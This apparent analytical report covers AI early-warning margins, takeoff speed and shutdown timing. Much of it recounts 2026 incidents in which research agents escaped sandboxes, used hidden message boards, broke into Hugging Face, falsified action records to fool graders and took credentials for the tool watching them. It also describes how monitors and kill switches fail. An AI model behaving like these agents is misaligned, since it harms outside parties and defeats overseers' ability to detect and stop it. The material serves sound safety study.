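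Howe's standards are a reasonable way to examine such a developer's claims. The developer should be able to name the ability it is forecasting, say when it expects that ability to appear, and report how often the same indicator has given false alarms. It should also have committed to the forecast before training the model. An indicator found by looking back over a finished run has not yet met that last requirement.

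## Estimating how long there is to act

Critics also object that even a visible sign of a sudden, general gain in capability would leave no time to act. Whether they are right depends on how fast capability grows and how far below the dangerous level a developer sets its warning threshold.

### Safety margins and check intervals

A safety margin is the gap between the level of capability at which a developer raises the alarm and the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Checks have to be frequent enough that one falls inside the gap, with time left over. If m is the margin, counted in doublings of capability, and T is the time one doubling takes, the timing condition becomes:

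m × T > check interval + time to review and stop

In a hypothetical example, a developer sets its alarm level one doubling of capability below the dangerous level, checks every 30 days, and needs 20 days to review a result and stop. Stopping can then take up to 50 days after the model passes the alarm level. If capability doubles every 120 days, the developer has at least 70 days to spare. If it doubles every 30 days, a model that passes the alarm level just after one check reaches the dangerous level by the next check, and the developer stops it 20 days too late.

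A wider margin would fix this. At the faster pace, the developer needs a margin of 50/30, or about 1.7, doublings, so the alarm has to go off at 31 percent of the dangerous level. At the slower pace, 75 percent is low enough. A lower alarm level also means the developer will stop more often for models that were still far from dangerous.

Continuous monitoring removes most of the wait between checks. The scheme then needs only the 20 days for review and stopping, and it works even if capability doubles every 30 days. Anthropic already monitors conduct continuously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 Anthropic agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that an online monitor screened every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carried it out. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts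 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a model's capability typically takes it at least one to two weeks. The runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. A developer that relied on such a test would be acting on information that was already a week or two old.

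No schedule helps if a model crosses the whole margin in one step, so every scheme of this kind assumes that capability grows smoothly enough to avoid such a jump.

### The margins developers have set

Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully tested one, or had received six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. Anthropic counted the fine-tuning and similar improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect more precisely.

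The compute rule, unlike the calendar rule, adjusts to the speed of progress. In an example from the company's later policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months, so the six-month calendar rule applies first. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the compute rule would require a new assessment after 3.8 months, while a developer with only the calendar rule would still wait six months.

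The current approach is looser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, requires a risk report every three to six months. If the company decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed publicly, it must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days. These deadlines apply to publication, so outsiders cannot use them to work out how often the company tests.

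For automated research, the policy sets the threshold at models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or at a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. It adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible". Without an earlier threshold, the developer has no alarm level below the dangerous level, and m is zero.

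OpenAI can use its High capability threshold as an early warning for its Critical one. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this explicitly for AI self-improvement, requiring the company to have made significant progress on safety and security by the time a model reaches High. However, OpenAI ties most of its capability tests to deployment, and it tests a model partway through development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

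Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not make large jumps relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort. The paper argues that large jumps have been rare in the history of technology and that machine learning performance has mostly risen smoothly with scale. If the assumption holds, developers can test safeguards on slightly weaker systems and correct the safeguards before stronger systems arrive.

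Google DeepMind assumes that a system will pass through every intermediate level of capability, but this does not guarantee any particular amount of calendar time. The company also allows that AI could accelerate research, which would make the inputs to AI development grow faster. A system could still pass through every level within a week.

### How fast capability has grown

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR estimates it using the time human experts take on the tasks. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months in its original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a faster pace since 2023, with a doubling time of about 129 days (95 percent confidence interval 104 to 158).

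The invented scheme has 79 days to spare if the time horizon doubles every 129 days, and 54 if it doubles every 104. By this measure, recent growth has been slow enough for a monthly check to give useful notice. Anthropic's old six-month interval looks less adequate, because at the 129-day rate the time horizon would grow by 1.4 doublings between assessments. With 20 days for review, the company would have needed a margin of about 1.6 doublings.

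Alarm levels also go out of date quickly. The 2025 policy treated the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks as an early checkpoint for automated research. Nine months after the policy took effect, METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the task length at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. That estimate is now about 12 hours. A 50% success rate is not quite what the policy described, but a developer that set its alarm at that checkpoint in May 2025 would have needed a new one by the following spring.

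METR's test has since reached the limit of what it can measure. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The Decoder notes that only five of the test's 228 tasks are that long.

Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The two estimates differ by about 4.6 doublings, or 19 months of growth at the recent rate. A margin has to cover measurement error as well as growth between checks, so a margin of one doubling would be too small for a test this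 uncertain.

The Remote Labor Index shows faster growth. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The success rate had doubled about four times in little more than a year, or about once every three months.

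A percentage that has reached 41 can double only once more, so that rate can't be extrapolated into the future. The gap between models is more useful. Anthropic's results also gave about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so the difference between two of the company's own models was nearly a full doubling. A developer that tested only finished models could have gone straight from the alarm level to the dangerous one.

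Some abilities may also grow faster than the headline measures suggest. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates the length of task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and suggests that this ability has begun to grow considerably faster. Such growth would shorten the time available to act.

### When AI does the research

The measured rates come from a period when people did most AI research, and that is changing. Anthropic estimates from its internal work records that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. An AI leads a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. By the same estimate, no part of the work was fully autonomous.

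OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and they still set the priorities.

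A steady rise in automation could produce a late and steep rise in the speed of research. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 50 percent it would go twice as fast, at 90 percent ten times, and at 99 percent a hundred times. The real effect depends on which tasks remain and how long they wait for computers. Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

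In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought modelled what might happen after AI fully automates AI research, assuming the supply of computer chips stays fixed. The model has three main inputs: how much automation initially speeds up software progress, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

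The second input, r, is the number of times software doubles in quality when total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research effort. Under these assumptions, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, progress accelerates until it nears the limits, and if r is below 1, it slows down. Davidson and Houlden's central guess of about 1.2 makes each doubling 11 percent shorter than the last. Their range runs from 0.4, at which each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, to 3.6, at which it takes about 40 percent less time.

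They conclude that there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress happening in that time. If capability doubles every 120 days beforehand, three years of progress in one year means a doubling every 40 days. The scheme would be too slow with monthly checks but fast enough with continuous monitoring. Ten years of progress in one year means a doubling every 12 days, which is too fast even for continuous monitoring because review and stopping alone take 20 days.

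The initial speed-up matters more for warnings than the later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden's central guess is about eightfold, which would cut a 120-day software doubling time to 15 days as soon as the automated researchers started work. Both inputs are largely guesswork, so the percentages deserve little weight. The model is more useful for showing that a safety margin chosen at today's pace can become inadequate without any jump in capability.

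Developers may also recognise such an acceleration too late. One of OpenAI's two signs of Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, four weeks), sustained for several months. If "several" means three, the company would confirm the sign after about three more generations of models. Its other sign, an AI agent better than human research scientists, could come earlier, but only if a test can recognise such an agent. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models now score too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability for the tests to separate them.

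Surveys of staff are a poor substitute. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's previous risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the size and framing of the staff survey and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warns that extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking both how much of the research is automated and whether oversight keeps pace with it. That would be closer to what the timing condition requires, since a developer needs to know how its response time changes along with T.

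### Gradual and fast takeoff

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. In a gradual takeoff, as he defines it, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This would still be much faster than any growth in history.

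He reasons that many people are trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds a system with an enormous effect, someone will have built a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. He argues that humans pulled away from chimpanzees abruptly because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so he expects them not to leave such a large gain unused.

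Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks developers could leave a source of sudden capability gains unused because they do not know where it is. He puts more weight on the human case, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain had enormous effects. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes slightly fewer than one further fission and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more. A small improvement could take AI research across a similar threshold. He doubts that economic data would provide a warning, since regulation and slow adoption could keep output looking normal until very late.

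Christiano's argument is stronger for abilities that people can sell or measure. A company would notice if an AI could nearly do a programmer's job, but it might not notice if a model could nearly deceive its auditors, because nobody is competing to sell that ability. The record so far supports Christiano in one respect, since time horizons have grown along a fairly steady exponential curve. But the pace has surprised him. He once gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One forecast is weak evidence, and progress can be faster than expected without being discontinuous.

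The two views have more similar implications for a developer's safeguards than they seem to. The takeoff Yudkowsky describes could cross any safety margin in one step. Christiano's would give developers weaker systems to learn from, but at its fastest it could still be too fast for a 50-day scheme.

### How much notice the Astra threshold gave

OpenAI's Astra model provides a real example of a developer using an alarm level set below a danger level. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra. OpenAI therefore had about six months' notice from the lower threshold, more than three times what the invented scheme needs.

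The tests of Astra gave much less warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the results came from evaluations over the previous few days and that the company had reached its conclusion the night before. The results showed a model that might already be at the Critical level, rather than one approaching it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, as only High, so no finished model provided a measurement between the two levels.

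According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company acted on the first result and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September. A rule that required confirmation before a pause would have used up 25 days, half of the 50 in the invented scheme.

The confirmation also shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. A developer can't tell from a perfect score how far above the threshold a model is, or how far above it the next one will be.

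The six months helped OpenAI prepare, but it had not finished. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update its rules before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, it was still describing framework changes it had yet to make, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until they met the new security standard.

Reaching Critical capability does not by itself make a catastrophe unavoidable. OpenAI found late that Astra had reached that level, but still released the model on 3 September with safeguards that it judged sufficient. However, the framework lists hacking of OpenAI's own infrastructure among the dangers at that level, and the company was already running Astra in the weeks before the finding, partly to test its new security measures. If that level had been enough for a model to escape, OpenAI might not have learned of the danger until after the escape.

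## Timing detection and shutdown in the incidents of 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 left records detailed enough to measure detection delay and response time on real misconduct. Neither ended in catastrophe, so neither had a true point of no return. In the break-in at Hugging Face, the nearest equivalent is when OpenAI's agents first ran their own commands on that company's servers, because stopping them after that could limit the damage but not prevent the break-in.

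### From the first message to the alert

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. It used a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with each other. The company had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

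The first signs came about two months earlier, during training runs for new research models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. (Agents had already written a stray file to the same server on 20 April, but that is much weaker evidence of misconduct than a request for help.)

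On 26 May, 46 days before the breach, agents used the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity in the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

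A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. While restoring it on 5 July, staff found an unauthorised account and signs that agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, which erased the message board. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents had regained internet access and set up a new board.

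The attackers ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access in several of the company's computing clusters. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was affected.

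The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the breach and seven days after Hugging Face had ended it. The lead time from the first message to the breach was 60 days, and the detection delay, from the first message to the alert, was 68 days.

### Why the early signs did not stop the tests

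The 68-day delay ended with the alert that led OpenAI to understand what was happening. Some of its staff had seen part of the problem after two weeks. If OpenAI had begun shutting the agents down then, it would have stopped them more than a month before the breach, even if the shutdown had taken several days. For the remaining 54 days, the company had evidence of the misconduct but did not act on what it meant.

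OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two main reasons. The first is that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. Before the incident, the company mainly monitored its internal coding agents and many of its frontier training runs. The Next Web reports that since August the monitoring has covered all training and testing with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol.

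People noticed the activity without monitors, so missing monitors explain only part of the delay. More of it came from staff not passing on what they had seen. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders dealt with a compromised server by closing the known security holes, then restarted the same kind of test with models that had learned to look for other holes.

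The company's technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter summary, published the same day, says they should have. The evidence better supports the summary, because on 27 June the staff had an alarm, a correct diagnosis and 14 days to spare, and lacked only a decision to stop.

The sensors worked, but staff dismissed the evidence, which security engineers call a failure of assessment. Better sensors would have helped only if they had produced evidence that was harder to dismiss. An agent's written plan to break into another company might have been harder to dismiss than a network alarm, which looks almost normal during a hacking test.

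### What the training records contained

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model. In one run, agents had increasingly probed the computers and networks around them in ways their tasks did not allow. Training rewarded some of this probing, for example when one agent found and copied a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate.

The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level through the run, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply. A developer that tracked only the total would have missed this increase, so a monitor's usefulness depends partly on how finely it sorts misconduct.

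These warning signs were the most useful kind because they grew gradually and appeared before the breach. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this specific behaviour. Without those improvements, the monitors might have missed part of the rise in May.

Even without a monitor, a developer could decide in advance which runs to watch most closely, based on whether its models had ever solved the task and how long the agents could reason. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), some of which may be impossible, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part in those discussions.

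OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the breach. It reached this figure by testing the monitors on records of the incident. A separate reviewing model, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tried.

A day would have been enough if staff had responded as fast as they did on 19 July. But the estimate covers only the page to staff, not their response to it. Someone would have had to take the page more seriously than their colleagues took the alarm on 27 June. The estimate also comes from monitors improved with hindsight, so it is better evidence about a repeat of this incident than about a different one.

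### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. The alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, which may account for some of the delay.

The agents kept working in the meantime. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. Just before 16:00 they took control of one of the machines the server ran on, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account eight hours later.

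Throughout the hours of the response, the agents kept gaining access, which gave them more ways to resist a shutdown, but their underlying ability did not change.

OpenAI stopped the tests before it had shut down every copy of the model. It had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models. On 25 July the company halted training and use of the main research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another version, which was little used and which it had since identified. The response time was five and a half hours to the first action and ten days to the last known shutdown. The longer figure is the relevant one if a single overlooked copy could cause the harm.

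### Checking OpenAI's account

Most of these dates come from OpenAI, which had reasons to present its response favourably. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The researchers took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

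OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. The investigators therefore could not confirm the 68 days, the estimate of "more than a day" or the five and a half hours. They found some support for the early dates, however. One transcript from 26 June shows an agent finding a message board already in use, and several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May.

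Wijk and colleagues' findings make OpenAI's estimate more plausible in one respect, since a monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have found plenty of evidence. About 1,200 agents used the main board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote openly that it went beyond their task. "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope," one reasoned, but it carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found only a few weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people.

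But the agents did try to deceive the program that marked their work. They wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained each answer, so they developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the record shows a different action from the one the agent took, or contains a false result. All the cases the investigators found were small tests.

This finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in its technical report that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that the investigators received. Until OpenAI explains the difference, outsiders cannot be sure that its monitors would always have had an accurate record of what the agents did. A monitor could still have caught these agents, because their reasoning and the steps they took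 to set up the deception remained visible.

None of the agents in the transcripts alerted a human. Between three and six considered reporting what they saw. The reasons they gave for not doing so included that it was not their job and that they had no way to do it. A few agents refused to take part because they thought the hacking was wrong. Their refusals were also warning signs, but no monitor was reading them at the time.

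The investigation also shows that OpenAI had little to do with ending the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the runs unexpectedly, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Without that stoppage, the most active coordinators might have had another day inside Hugging Face's systems.

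Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues could not read them all. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They noticed no lies but are not confident they would have detected any. A company that uses one of its own models to monitor another takes a similar risk.

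The public record of the early signs may also be incomplete. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had posted messages on a public German wiki in June. An administrator was deleting pages there by 19 June, so at least one trace of the misconduct was publicly visible three weeks before the breach. One agent created a backup page where it would survive longer. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company kept the incident quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

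### The training run of 20 September

An escape tested OpenAI's new monitoring on Sunday 20 September. An agent working on an information-search task found a way to send questions to a public chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first such escape the company had reported since it announced its new safeguards on 18 August.

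The Insider reports that this time a second model monitoring the training run caught the behaviour. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer acknowledged it within another three. The detection delay fell from 68 days to at most 18 minutes.

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the automatic stop then failed and the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped.

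The reviewer's quick acknowledgement therefore achieved very little. Someone who expects an automatic system to stop dangerous runs may assume that a run still going has passed the system's checks. If that happened here, having the automatic stop was worse than having none during those two and a half hours, because it gave staff a reason to wait. The run continued for about five times as long as the 30 minutes staff had to clear a severe alert under OpenAI's August rule.

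Noticing the behaviour and stopping it took up to two hours and 48 minutes in total, and nearly 90 percent of that was response time. The same speed would have been enough for any danger with a lead time of more than about three hours. It would have been ample in May, when the breach was two months away. But in July, once the agents had run their first command on Hugging Face, they needed less than two hours to spread to more of its servers and collect cloud credentials.

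The agent in September did far less harm than those in July, so the two incidents are not a controlled comparison of the old monitoring with the new. Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If it did, the 18 minutes measure how quickly OpenAI noticed one incident that weekend but do not measure how many others it missed.

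### What the 35 seconds leave out

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, its central service for cutting off model output, which directly addresses the September failure. Whenever a research job requests model output, the software that runs the model first checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.

Researchers write and change the code for their own jobs all the time, so a stop mechanism inside that code could easily break. OpenAI instead put the control in the much smaller set of programs that all the jobs use to run models, so stopping a job does not depend on the job's own code. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request until it is working again. When OpenAI announced the system, this last protection already covered frontier research, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days.

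The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Raj explains that the delay exists because the software temporarily stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room's shutdown time is measured from when it receives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that this excludes the time needed to notice the problem and decide to intervene. If Control Room had been in place on 20 September, and the order had been sent as soon as the reviewer acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the behaviour began. The system would have made no difference on 27 June, because staff had decided to let the run continue.

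Control Room also stops only what the model does next. A research job can keep running after it loses access to the model, and so can any program an agent has already started on an outside computer. In July, the agents left software on Hugging Face's servers that would have kept running after the agents themselves were stopped. A model that had copied itself to outside computers could also run there without Control Room's approval.

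According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or figures on how often staff have used it and how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35 seconds are best read as the maximum delay if the mechanism works as designed, which the automatic stop in September did not.

### The measured delays

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. The disclosure dates do not show how long Anthropic took to notice the break-ins, so the table covers only OpenAI.

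| Incident | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First message to first sighting by staff | About 2 weeks |
| Hugging Face | First message to commands on Hugging Face's servers | 60 days |
| Hugging Face | First message to the alert that led to discovery | 68 days |
| Hugging Face | Alarm of 27 June to the alert of 19 July | 22 days |
| Hugging Face | Alert of 19 July to the first runs being stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |
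| Hugging Face | Alert of 19 July to the last known shutdown | 10 days |
| 20 September | Behaviour to alert | Within 15 minutes |
| 20 September | Alert to acknowledgement | Within 3 minutes |
| 20 September | Acknowledgement to manual shutdown | About 2½ hours |
| Control Room, as designed | Order to the end of model output | At most 35 seconds |

Automation has made detection far faster than it was in the spring. Progress in human response is harder to see. The response in September took two and a half hours, about half as long as on 19 July, but both responses were slow compared with the agents.

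### Agents that left traces

The agents in these incidents were clumsy. They overloaded a server that OpenAI depended on, posted tens of thousands of messages where staff could read them, and wrote down what they were doing and why they thought it was wrong. They also did not need to attack Hugging Face, because most had already worked out the answers and OpenAI's marking program would have accepted them. The program did not perform the check the agents were trying to defeat.

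Layers that reveal misconduct can work when the misconduct is this visible, and the September incident suggests that they can work within minutes if someone has switched them on. But in the first incident, OpenAI had many more signs than it needed and still found out too late, so even visible misconduct may not be noticed in time.

The same figures cannot be applied to a far more capable system. They come only from cases that were found, so they underrepresent the cases that are harder to find. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents since July, so even fairly crude misconduct had gone unreported. The 18-minute detection delay comes from a single case, in which the agent did not hide.

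A more capable model might also remove the signs that gave these agents away. It could do more of its thinking without writing it down, and it would be less likely to crash the server it was using. The July agents took some steps in this direction by falsifying parts of their own records and, on 19 July, obtaining credentials for a security tool meant to detect them. They made little use of either against human overseers. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents that tampered with their records took so little care with their written reasoning, which would have exposed them. A model that better understood who reads its records and reasoning would probably be more careful with both.

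More capable agents would also shorten the lead time. The agents needed three days to get from their new message board to Hugging Face's servers, partly because they duplicated work, ignored one another's requests to wait and pursued ideas that didn't work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI can rehearse until its staff reliably stop a run within minutes of an alert, but rehearsals with today's models cannot show whether a much stronger model would trigger the alert.

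## Deciding what counts as an alarm and who must stop

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had an alarm and a correct diagnosis, but they let the tests run anyway. People who see a warning sign often have reasons to carry on. The sign may be false, stopping a training run is expensive, and it may be nobody's job to order a stop.

Competition also discourages developers from stopping. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading AI developers increasingly thought they might soon have to slow down, but that none was in a position to do so alone. More than 1,200 of their employees had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. A developer that stops alone bears all the losses and may prevent nothing if a rival builds the same system.

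### How many alarms are real

Suppose that 1 percent of models are dangerous, and that an alarm sounds for 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 2 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, ten are dangerous and the alarm catches nine of them. It also sounds for about 20 of the 990 safe models. Only nine of the 29 or so alarms are therefore real:

chance that an alarm is real = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.31

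An alarm raises the chance of danger from 1 percent to 31 percent, even though more than two in three alarms are false. If no alarm sounds, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent.

These results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous, and nobody knows what it is. If one model in ten is dangerous, 83 percent of the alarms are real, but if one in 1,000 is dangerous, only 4 percent are. Two people who assume different base rates can therefore disagree about whether to stop after the same alarm, even though both reason correctly.

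A second check can settle many of these cases. If it has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, a model that sets off both alarms has about a 95 percent chance of being dangerous. The second check helps much less if both go off for the same innocent reason, such as the model being assigned to write about hacking.

### When a probable false alarm justifies stopping

Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, s the chance that stopping would then prevent the catastrophe, L the cost of the catastrophe and C the cost of stopping. On average, stopping is worth it if:

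p × s × L > C

If p is 0.31 and s is 1, the catastrophe has to be only 3.2 times as bad as the stop. If a rival would probably cause the same catastrophe anyway, making s 0.1, it has to be 32 times as bad. Critics of the AI companies are worried about human extinction, and a pause delays work by weeks or months, so either threshold is easy to meet.

This condition may even be too easy to meet. If the catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as the stop and s is 1, stopping is worth it whenever p is above 0.1 percent. About that much risk remains when the alarm stays silent, so the developer should stop whether or not it sounds. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this conclusion in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they say the case for halting frontier development is already strong and advise against waiting for a clearer warning.

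A developer that means to keep building has to choose when to stop, and it can reasonably require stronger evidence for more disruptive stops. Halting one run for an hour to investigate causes little disruption, so even a weak sign is enough. Cancelling a release or shutting down training for months needs stronger evidence, which the investigation may provide.

### The Titan's hull

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another part of the online companion, that measurements are of little use to people who do not know what they mean. Their example is a submarine accident. OceanGate, a company co-founded by Stockton Rush, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a five-person submersible called Titan. When people said that its carbon-fibre hull would fail, the company answered that acoustic sensors and strain gauges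 would give advance warning.

In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told senior managers that repeated dives could damage the hull. He said monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail catastrophically within milliseconds. He refused to authorise tests with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. Two months later, industry experts and oceanographers sent OceanGate a letter warning of disaster.

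On 15 July 2022, passengers on the Titan heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges then showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency, and the Titan made a few more deep dives without trouble. On 18 June 2023 it imploded, killing Rush and everyone else aboard.

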